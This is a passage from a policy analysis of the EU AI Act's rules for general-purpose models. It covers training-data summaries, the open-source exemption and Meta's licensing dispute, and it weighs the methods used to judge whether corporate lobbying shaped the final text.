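| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C |

The grades are the lab's own judgement, based on 242 checks. Its method counts optional questions as mandatory, so a mediocre grade does not prove that a provider broke the law. The lab also lists 46 models without a summary, 14 of them from Google, but calls that analysis preliminary. Google sometimes publishes one document for a whole family of models, and such documents may cover some of the models on the list.

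By August the lab had found no provider that named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, which makes it harder for website owners to block them. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries listed no scraped domains.

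These omissions did not result from lobbying. The template calls for the missing information, so the AI Office could demand it without changing the rules, and the lab says the office is investigating. The broad ranges, by contrast, let a provider follow the template fully and still reveal little about how much of each kind of data it used.

Developers wanted no copyright rules in the Act, but it ended up with more of them than Parliament had proposed. They got only some of the details they wanted, most clearly on third-party datasets, and the final commitments on crawling went against them. They lost less on energy, because they have to record how much their models consume but don't have to reduce it.

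The principle is now in dispute again. The Commission has been consulting on how to improve payment for creators while giving AI developers easier access to their work. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a system of collective payment, and Mistral called for a European levy earlier that year. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, defends the existing opt-out as balanced. Biga contrasts it with licences for every work and with a "rebuttable presumption" of use, which would require a developer to show that it had not used a work. This presumption would shift the burden of proof that Pfister Fetz complained about onto the companies that objected to carrying it in 2025.

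## The exemption for open-source models

Two of the four duties in Article 53(1) concern documentation, and they do not apply to many models that developers give away under an open-source licence. The other two, a copyright policy and a training summary, apply to every general-purpose AI model. Large companies, start-ups, volunteer groups and research organisations all argued for lighter treatment of open-source models in 2023, so it is hard to tell whose demands legislators were responding to.

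### What the exemption covers

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own computers and change it. Article 53(2) exempts providers of such models from both documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. These exemptions apply only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and usage.

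This public information partly replaces the missing documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require it to describe at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. A downstream company therefore still gets much of what Article 53 would otherwise have given it. The authorities lose more, because an exempt provider need not keep a record of how it trained and tested the model or how much energy the model used. The provider must still cooperate with the Commission, which can ask it questions.

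The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that the copyright and training duties still apply to open-source models because published weights reveal little about the training data. A novelist could download a model's weights without learning whether the developer had copied her books. *Recital 104* also says that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk, so the exemption does not cover such models.

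### Licences and payment

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and they are strict about what counts as a free and open-source licence. A licence that withholds any one of the four rights (access, use, modification and distribution) does not qualify. The Commission gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

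- allowing only research or non-commercial use
- forbidding users to pass the model on
- requiring an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A developer may still require users to credit it, or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may verify who is downloading the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective criteria, so a developer could probably ban users from building weapons but not from building a rival product.

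The model must also be free of charge, and the Commission interprets payment broadly. A developer loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. It also loses the exemption if users must buy support to run the model, or if academics use it free while businesses pay. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access counts as payment unless the developer needs the data only to keep the model secure and gains nothing commercially from it.

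The exemption allows optional services, including premium versions with more advanced features. A start-up can therefore give one model away to attract customers and sell them a better one without losing the exemption for the free model.

### Three models compared

Suppose three developers outside the EU each publish the weights of a language model. The first trained its model with 10^24 operations, and its licence asks users only to credit the developer. The second uses the same licence but trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the compute threshold. The third used as much compute as the first, but its licence requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users to negotiate a separate one.

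| Duty | Small open model | Large open model | Small model with a user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | Yes | No |

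The third developer doesn't qualify for the exemption, although nearly everyone can use its model free of charge. It could qualify by deleting one clause from its licence. The second can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but citing the open licence won't be enough.

The exemption does not depend on the developer's size. A small open model from one of the world's largest companies gets the same exemption as one from a group of students, provided the licence and the published information qualify.

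Very small models do not need the open-source exemption. The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 operations, so a limited model trained with 10^22 operations has no duties under Chapter V. The Commission had proposed a different figure for public consultation, but changed it after deciding that the smallest models among its original examples, which academics and research non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover. That decision probably helped some university groups more than the open-source exemption did.

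People who adapt someone else's model are also unlikely to face many obligations at present. The Commission expects few modifications to be large enough to make the person responsible a provider, and that person's duties would cover only the modification. This largely meets Stability AI's earlier objection to Parliament's text.

### What Mistral wanted

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made an argument that would have exempted closed models as well. In October 2023 he called his company's models "middleware" and said that developers who build applications on them should make those applications safe, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). A month later he compared the models to the programming language C, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2023). Mensch argued that people can write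 malware in C, but the law bans the malware rather than the language.

The comparison is weak, because C does nothing until somebody writes a program, while a language model already has knowledge and abilities from its training. Mensch also opposed any limits on open release. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he said in TIME's *Mistral AI*. Verfassungsblog (2023), discussing Mistral's open release of its Mixtral model, accepted that open models make the market more competitive but described "significant public safety concerns" about releasing them. A developer that publishes weights can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

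The exemption gave Mensch only a modest part of what he wanted. Mistral must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content for its small open models, and any model above the systemic-risk threshold is subject to the full set of duties.

### What open-source organisations wanted

Six organisations published a joint position, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, in July 2023. Two of them, Hugging Face and Microsoft-owned GitHub, were companies that host other people's work. Hugging Face then hosted more than 250,000 models. EleutherAI and LAION are non-profit research groups that release models and datasets. The other two were Open Future and Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work.

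Hosting companies and EleutherAI wanted similar rules for different reasons. The companies depend on people uploading models, so they had a commercial interest in uploads not counting as putting a product on the market. EleutherAI's more basic problem was complying at all. It had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal existence, and Article 28b would have required somebody to keep a model's documents for ten years. Volunteers also couldn't run a formal quality management system, which needs dedicated staff, or measure the electricity used by computers that belonged to someone else.

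LAION's work illustrates the argument that openness allows outside scrutiny. A journalist investigating the photo app Lensa found that it produced sexualised pictures of women. Because LAION had published the dataset behind the app's image model, the journalist could search it and find pictures that made such output more likely. An outsider could not have done this with a closed model.

The coalition's six members proposed baseline requirements for every foundation model on the market, open or closed, covering transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models in commercial use or above some threshold. The adopted Act is more lenient. Below the compute threshold, it requires no risk assessment or data governance from any provider, and it exempts open models from the documentation that the coalition had been willing to accept.

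Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also asked for obligations that matched what open-source developers could manage, in a 2023 letter to Parliament's negotiators titled *The AI Act and Foundation Models*. It said in a footnote that it had small community projects in mind and was not trying to exempt its own commercial activities. During the November deadlock, Mozilla suggested "targeted exceptions in well-justified cases", which would let a small company or research non-profit releasing an advanced open model apply to have certain duties waived.

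The Act's exemption is almost the reverse of what Mozilla proposed. It is automatic, applies regardless of the developer's size or resources, and excludes the most advanced models, where Mozilla thought a struggling non-profit might most need help. Mozilla's version would have been fairer to small developers, but officials would have had to judge every application.

Law and Krier (2023), in *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act*, also argued for separate treatment of open-source foundation models. Both worked at Google DeepMind, a company that mostly sells closed models, but their paper was research and not a statement of what Google wanted from legislators.

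These groups disagreed most sharply about whether there should be binding rules. Mozilla and Open Future both opposed the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy proposed, and Mozilla wrote that voluntary commitments had failed "time and time again" in the tech industry. Mistral could use the non-profits' arguments about competition and transparency, but the non-profits wanted binding rules that small developers could follow, while Mensch wanted the models left out of them.

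### Meta and the meaning of "open source"

Meta had a particular interest in the definition of open source. It calls its Llama models open source, but their licence forbids using them to train other AI systems and requires the most successful companies that build on them to negotiate special terms. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says these restrictions are incompatible with that definition.

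In his talk *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, Maris (2025), the initiative's policy analyst in Brussels, says Meta argued that AI differs so much from software that the old definition no longer applies, and that giving AI to everyone without restrictions would be dangerous. He thought Meta was winning, with far more lobbyists than the open-source community. Maris represented the other side of the dispute, so his account of Meta's arguments may be incomplete.

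He also mentioned a letter that members of Parliament were preparing with the initiative's support. It appeared in April 2025 as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025). The 31 members who signed it included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who belonged to opposing political groups. The signatories named Llama and asked the Commission to rule that models with such restrictions were not open source under the Act.

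Three months later, the guidelines disqualified licences with user limits. Llama's ban on training other AI systems probably disqualifies its licence too, because the Commission accepts restrictions on use only for reasons of safety. The letter may have helped, but Article 53(2) already required a licence that allows use and distribution, so officials could have reached the same conclusion from the law alone.

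Meta's side did better on two other points. The members of Parliament had complained that companies withheld information about training data, and the initiative's definition of open-source AI requires developers to share their data or describe it in detail. The exemption requires neither. Developers must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and usage, and the training summary is much less detailed than the description the initiative requires. The Commission also allowed restrictions for safety, although the letter described an exemption for licences "without restrictions on user or use case". Meta was not alone in favouring such restrictions. The coalition's paper praised BLOOM, a model built by more than a thousand researchers and released under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

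*Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (Willison, 2025) discusses a theory that Meta insists on calling Llama open source because of the Act's special rules for open-source models. Meta was already using the term in summer 2023, when no draft exempted open foundation models. The Act therefore can't be the original reason, but it may have given Meta another reason to keep using the term.

### Whether companies obtained the exemption

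Parliament's position of June 2023 exempted open-source "AI components" but explicitly left out foundation models, so it does not show that legislators wanted to exempt open-source foundation models before Mistral's lobbying peaked. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) points out that neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had any provision for open source.

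Maris says he was responsible for the original exemption. At the time, he was an assistant to a member of Parliament, and late in the negotiations he asked what the Act would do about open source. He now admits that the drafting was too loose. His account is good evidence that the idea of an exemption came from inside Parliament, but it doesn't explain how the exemption came to include general-purpose models.

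Negotiators settled the exemption for open-source models in the final trilogue. On 7 December 2023, Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo (2023), in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*, reported on a leaked compromise that might exempt these models. Castro (2024), in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, says negotiators debated the question until the last hours because they were worried that many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models. Mistral, one of these start-ups, had direct access to the French government. The timing therefore makes corporate influence more plausible than Parliament's earlier exemption alone would suggest.

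The exemption's content fits the lobbying explanation less well. Mistral is a French company, so it gains nothing from the waiver of the duty to appoint an EU representative, which helps only developers outside the EU. The largest open models get no benefit, and Meta's licence terms keep the smaller Llama models out as well. The only other benefit is relief from two documentation duties. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) called these "relatively easy to meet" for any model that qualifies, because a well-run open-source project writes such documentation anyway.

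Open Future had campaigned for open-source developers but was unhappy with the result. It argued that the two tiers already gave these developers enough leeway, and that the extra exemption would let open models be less well documented than closed ones. Companies might then adopt an open licence just to avoid the paperwork. Open Future wanted negotiators to remove the exemption for models before the text was final. Creative Commons, which had signed the same joint paper, found the changes promising.

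Negotiators went further than the coalition had asked, and there is no public record of why. Mistral or the French government may have pressed for this. Negotiators may also have extended Parliament's exemption for components to cover models once the most capable models had their own tier. The second explanation doesn't involve lobbying, and it is at least as likely as the first because the exemption is worth little.

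The Open Source Initiative had a clearer effect on the code of practice. It applied to take part in the drafting and found that open-source projects could not comply with the first draft. One problem was acceptable use policies, in which a provider lists what users may not do. A developer can't enforce such a policy on people who run the model on their own computers. The third draft made the policies optional for every provider, including those that sell only closed models. In a discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Maris wrote that an exemption for open-source systems alone would have satisfied him.

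## Whether a match between demand and text proves influence

Mistral wanted light rules for open models and the Act contains some, but so many others had asked for them that the match proves little about Mistral's influence. A similar doubt applies to the two tiers, the code of practice and the copyright rules. The documents show what companies asked for and what they got, but rarely whether their requests made a difference.

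Political scientists have struggled with this problem for decades. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews their methods and explains the difficulties. Companies can influence a law by lobbying officials, campaigning to change public opinion, or helping to choose who holds office. They can also influence it simply because governments worry about where they will invest. Lobbyists on opposite sides may cancel each other out, so a group that seems to have achieved nothing may have prevented an outcome it liked even less. A group that persuades officials before they publish a draft has little reason to lobby afterwards, so it may look as if it played no part.

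### Four methods and their weaknesses

Researchers who measure preference attainment compare what each group wanted with the final law. They can cover hundreds of groups at once and need no record of any meeting, which is a big advantage when negotiators settled the law's final terms in private. But the comparison doesn't show whether or how a demand influenced the text. It can also mislead when some demands matter more to a group than others. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on only 20 percent of issues and so looks weak, though it may have won on every issue it really cared about.

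Process tracing, the method used in Wang's thesis, follows what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and what then changed. A researcher who studies only a few cases can learn nearly everything relevant about each and consider rival explanations. The method works badly when records are missing, because a researcher who insists on evidence for every step may conclude that a company had no influence when its influence was merely undocumented. Lobbying of national governments over the AI Act left few records.

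Researchers who trace events also lack a common standard for judging influence. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' shipping forum that strongly opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution. The EU did not set up the fund, but the case study found that the forum was not particularly influential because its influence "only touched upon technical questions". Dür disagrees, arguing that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Much of the dispute over Chapter V and the code was also technical, so two people could agree on every event and still disagree about who had influence.

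A simpler method is to ask lobbyists to assess their own or each other's influence, or to ask outside experts. Political scientists call the result attributed influence. In principle it covers every channel, including unrecorded phone calls, but it measures reputation for influence. Lobbyists may exaggerate their success to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and officials tend to say that nobody influenced them. Dür reports that in EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Complaints about the code of practice were similar. Google said other participants outweighed model developers, while campaigners said developers had privileged access.

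Interviewers can also assume the answer before they start. For *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, a master's thesis at Iscte in Lisbon, Padeiro (2024) held confidential interviews with policymakers in the Council about lobbying by Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These policymakers are among the people best placed to know what happened there, but Padeiro "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying" in the introduction and sets out to demonstrate its impact. Such a study can describe how companies lobbied, but it is unlikely to find that they made no difference.

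The newest method uses software to compare texts. The political scientist Heike Klüver used it to measure preference attainment on a large scale, taking groups' positions from their submissions to Commission consultations, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2013) of her work. Other scholars have questioned whether the technique suits interest groups, though Klüver replied that none of their objections prevents its use. The method is fast and does not rely on anyone's memory.

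However, similar texts may only show that two people agree. In *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2024) compared position papers from 2,558 lobby groups with speeches by members of the European Parliament between 2014 and 2019. They had no verified list of real alignments to check their results against, so they used retweets and published meetings instead. They did not publish matches between individual politicians and lobbyists, because a false match could damage a politician's reputation. The same caution makes sense for the AI Act. Software would easily have found the identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers on the code, but that would not show what the drafters did with it.

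Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and therefore recommends using them together. Combining them helps but doesn't settle what to conclude when the two methods disagree.

### A worked example

Results can depend heavily on choices that researchers make before they calculate anything. On a made-up scale, 0 stands for the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no duties for general-purpose models, and 100 stands for Parliament's position of June 2023. For illustration, one researcher might put the adopted Act at 55, while another who thinks the lower tier is nearly worthless might put it at 35.

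Attainment is 100 minus the distance between what an actor wanted and the outcome. A firm that wanted no duties for models scores 100 − |0 − 55| = 45. A firm that says it wants 50 scores 100 − |50 − 55| = 95. A campaign group that wanted Parliament's text scores 55. None of these scores depends on whether the actor lobbied, so a firm that wanted 50 would still score 95 if it wrote no letters and met nobody.

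The scores also leave out where the negotiations started. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, show why this matters. Suppose actor A wants 20, actor B wants 50, and the outcome is 35. Both are 15 points away from what they wanted. But if the policy would have stayed at 20 without a new law, A has lost 15 points and B has gained 15. They therefore calculate success as the distance between an actor's ideal and the starting point, minus the distance between that ideal and the outcome:

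success = |ideal − start| − |ideal − outcome|

A positive result means that the law moved towards what the actor wanted. On the invented scale for model duties, the results are:

| What the actor wants | Attainment | Success, starting from 0 | Success, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duties for models (0) | 45 | −55 | +45 |
| Moderate duties (50) | 95 | +45 | +45 |
| Parliament's text (100) | 55 | +55 | −45 |

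The firm that wanted no duties lost heavily compared with the 2021 proposal but gained almost as much compared with Parliament's text. This is largely why campaigners could say that industry won while others said that developers lost.

Dür and colleagues use the reversion point, the policy that would apply if negotiators reached no agreement. If the trilogue had collapsed in December 2023, the EU would have had no AI Act and no duties for models, so the strict reversion point is 0. This favours the view that developers lost, although a collapse might only have postponed the rules. Starting from 100 is even less realistic, since Parliament could never have passed its text without the Council. The Spanish draft of early November 2023 is perhaps the fairest starting point for judging the last month of lobbying. If that draft sat at 65, the firm that wanted no duties gained ten points.

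The choice of starting point also affects real findings. Dür and colleagues studied 112 disputed issues in 70 legislative proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, they asked Commission officials to place 1,043 companies, associations and other groups on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue. Only 39 percent of business actors gained more than five points, and 44 percent lost more than five. Among citizen groups, the figures were 65 percent and 12 percent. The researchers explain that the Commission mostly proposes new regulation, which business tends to oppose. But 36 percent of the business actors wanted exactly what would have applied without a law, so they could not gain anything under this formula. Two earlier studies, one of them Klüver's, had found that the type of group made no difference to success.

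In the same data, business appears to do better when Parliament has less power. The average business actor lost about 3 points on laws where Parliament shared the power to decide, but gained about 24 where Parliament was mainly limited to giving an opinion. Parliament had no vote on the code of practice, so companies might have expected more success there than with the Act, although the study covered only legislation.

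All these calculations assume that the actor's stated demand is sincere. Suppose a firm asks for 0 as an opening bid but would be content with 50. It scores 45 when measured against its letters and 95 when measured against what it wanted. Another firm might want 0 but ask for 50 because that sounds reasonable, and its score would then be far too high. Microsoft changed its position in October 2023, so it would have two scores for one autumn. Mistral's contented reaction to the final text suggests that some of its demands were opening bids. Dür points out that interviewing lobbyists afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because they may still misrepresent what they wanted.

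Measuring the firm's influence also requires knowing what legislators would have adopted without its lobbying, which nobody knows. If they would have adopted 70, the firm, which wanted no duties, moved the law 15 points in its favor despite its low attainment score. If they would have adopted 55 anyway, its lobbying had no effect. If they would have adopted 45, its lobbying moved the law further from what it wanted, which is roughly what the journalist Luca Bertuzzi thought tended to happen to the large American companies. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) acknowledges that researchers can't measure influence directly and have to infer it, either from a group's success, resources and strategies or by working out what would have happened without the group.

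### What the systematic studies measured

Several researchers have studied the politics of the AI Act with larger samples, but most of their evidence predates any rules for general-purpose models. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) used responses to the consultation that the Commission held from February to June 2020 to prepare its proposal. From 1,216 contributions, they removed those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves. This left 505, of which 201 came from companies and business associations.

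The questionnaire asked respondents to rate the importance of six mandatory requirements from 1 to 5: the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers and estimated a score of 4.18 for business, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. Business strongly supported mandatory requirements but wanted laxer rules than the other groups, and the gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors.

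That is hard to reconcile with the campaign of 2023, when executives from about 150 companies warned that the Act would damage Europe. But the two groups were mostly different companies, and a company can more easily accept requirements for AI in general than detailed duties for its own product. Some answers in 2020 may also have been merely polite. Tallberg and colleagues did not try to measure influence, and their questions did not mention general-purpose models, so the study is useful mainly as a record of what businesses said they would accept before they saw a draft.

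Loehr's master's thesis at Lund University, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (2022), did try to measure lobbying success. Loehr used software to analyse the public consultation and found that civil society groups, though fewer in number, had done better than anticipated. Loehr argues that algorithms avoid the bias of interviews with lobbyists and officials. They do, but someone still has to choose the documents and decide what counts as a match. The thesis dates from July 2022, almost a year before Parliament adopted Article 28b, so its finding cannot apply to the dispute over foundation models.

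*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), another master's thesis, from Leiden University, does extend its analysis to the adopted Act. Of 440 position papers from the 2020 consultation, Lake kept the 326 that were in English and long enough. Lake assigned sentences to themes, such as innovation or fundamental rights, if they contained certain words. An algorithm then sorted the organisations into six groups with similar concerns. Companies and business associations made up about 70 percent of the group that Lake calls industry-oriented, but most groups were mixed. Lake then compared each group's themes with those of the final Act and those of the Commission's 2020 White Paper, the policy paper that was the subject of the consultation.

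The groups that stressed industry's concerns and innovation lost the most ground between the two documents, while those that wrote about standards, oversight and administration lost the least. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", in which claims that officials can turn into enforceable duties survive and broad appeals to innovation or ethics fade, because a law must specify who has to do what and who will check. On this view, the text could have changed without either industry or its critics winning.

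Filtering probably explains some of the difference between a policy paper and a law, but Lake's method exaggerates the difference. The words "regulation" and "regulatory" count towards the theme of governance, which grew by far the most. As an EU regulation, the Act calls itself "this Regulation" throughout, so it would score high on that theme whatever it contained. It is also unclear how much text the rules covered. Lake writes that they matched about 9 percent of sentences on average, but the appendix reports about half in a typical paper.

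More basically, legal form cannot explain the choices in dispute here. Article 28b was already a set of enforceable duties when negotiators cut it back. A threshold of 10^26 operations can be written into law as easily as one of 10^25, and so can a duty for every provider or only for some. Lake did not study the negotiations and says the thesis does not prove cause. The thesis cites Tallberg and colleagues as showing that shared beliefs matter more to influence than resources alone, but their study measured preferences, not influence.

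Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, cover the right period and reach the most alarming conclusion, that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Three of them work at the AI Accountability Lab, which also grades training summaries. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, moves between public office and industry, and exaggerated claims about technology. They then looked for these in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common justification for weaker rules, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

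Experts had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits, and 26 of those came from October 2023 to February 2024, when the last trilogue negotiations took place. The choice of articles mattered a great deal, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Judging what counted was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, as is normal in such work, but another team might well have reached a different total.

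The figure of 249 is therefore a count of reported behaviour, in the United States and Britain as well as the EU. An article about a company that lobbied and failed could add to it as easily as one about a company that succeeded. Birhane and colleagues say that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that it can't link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Like counts of lobby meetings, the study shows that companies tried to influence the rules in many ways, but its data are not enough to support the call for emergency action.

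### Testing individual changes

None of these studies traces a demand into Chapter V or the code, so the remaining option is to examine the changes one at a time. The case that a company influenced a change is stronger if the company asked for it before it was made, no other powerful actor wanted it, and the company had a plausible way to reach the people writing the text.

| Change | Did the demand come first? | Who else wanted it? | Possible route |
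|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties only for the most capable models | Google's did, but Microsoft's came after Spain had consulted governments | Spain, the Commission and some civil society groups | Papers sent to governments |
| No independent experts in Article 55 | Yes | Possibly the governments that opposed binding rules, and the United States in part | Papers sent to governments |
| Discrimination taken off the code's main list of risks | Yes | Nobody else of similar weight on record | Papers sent to governments, workshops with the drafters |
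| No check on third-party datasets in the code | Yes | COMMUNIA, for freely licensed data | Lobby papers, workshops with the drafters |
| No duty to measure environmental effects beyond energy use | Yes | Unclear | Papers sent to governments |
| Open-source exemption extended to models | Yes | Hosting companies, non-profits and researchers | Mistral's access to the French government |

Timing rarely rules out influence, because large companies asked for so many things so early that some request preceded almost any change in their favour. Timing is most useful when a demand arrives late, as Microsoft's call for a single top tier did. Even then, the date on a released paper shows only that the company had raised the idea by that date. It could have done so earlier in a phone call that left no written record.

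Knowing how a company could have reached lawmakers is even less help in telling cases apart, because Google and Microsoft could reach almost everyone involved. Such access matters more as evidence when the company is small. Few people would have expected Mistral, a start-up with 22 employees, to affect an EU law, but Cédric O's move there from the French government makes it plausible. Birhane and colleagues give his move as an example of the revolving door, though it shows only that Mistral could get its arguments heard.

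The most revealing question is whether others wanted the same thing. Others did want the tiers and the open-source exemption, which weakens the case for corporate influence on them but doesn't eliminate it. In Klüver's theory, as LSE summarises it, influence depends on the combined information, public support and economic power of everyone on the same side of an issue. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether Microsoft or the French government removed the independent experts, because each may have made the other more persuasive. Companies would then share the credit for a result that none of them could have achieved alone, and it would be harder to blame any one of them.

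The evidence of influence is strongest for the changes on discrimination and third-party datasets. In both cases, Google and Microsoft asked for the change before it was made and had access to the drafters, and there were few other likely explanations. The evidence on discrimination is still circumstantial, because the drafters gave a legal reason that they may sincerely have believed. The evidence on datasets is slightly stronger, because the measure survived two rounds of redrafting and disappeared only after the companies complained about it.

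There is no match to examine when legislators refused a demand, such as removing the copyright disclosure duty. Developers may still have had influence there if their resistance prevented something stricter, like a public list of every protected work, but nobody has found a draft that would show this.

Only the drafters' own notes come close to proving that lobbying influenced the rules. In them, the drafters attribute the later deadline for model reports to providers' objections. This is better evidence than any match between a lobbying letter and the rules, but the change to the deadline was small.
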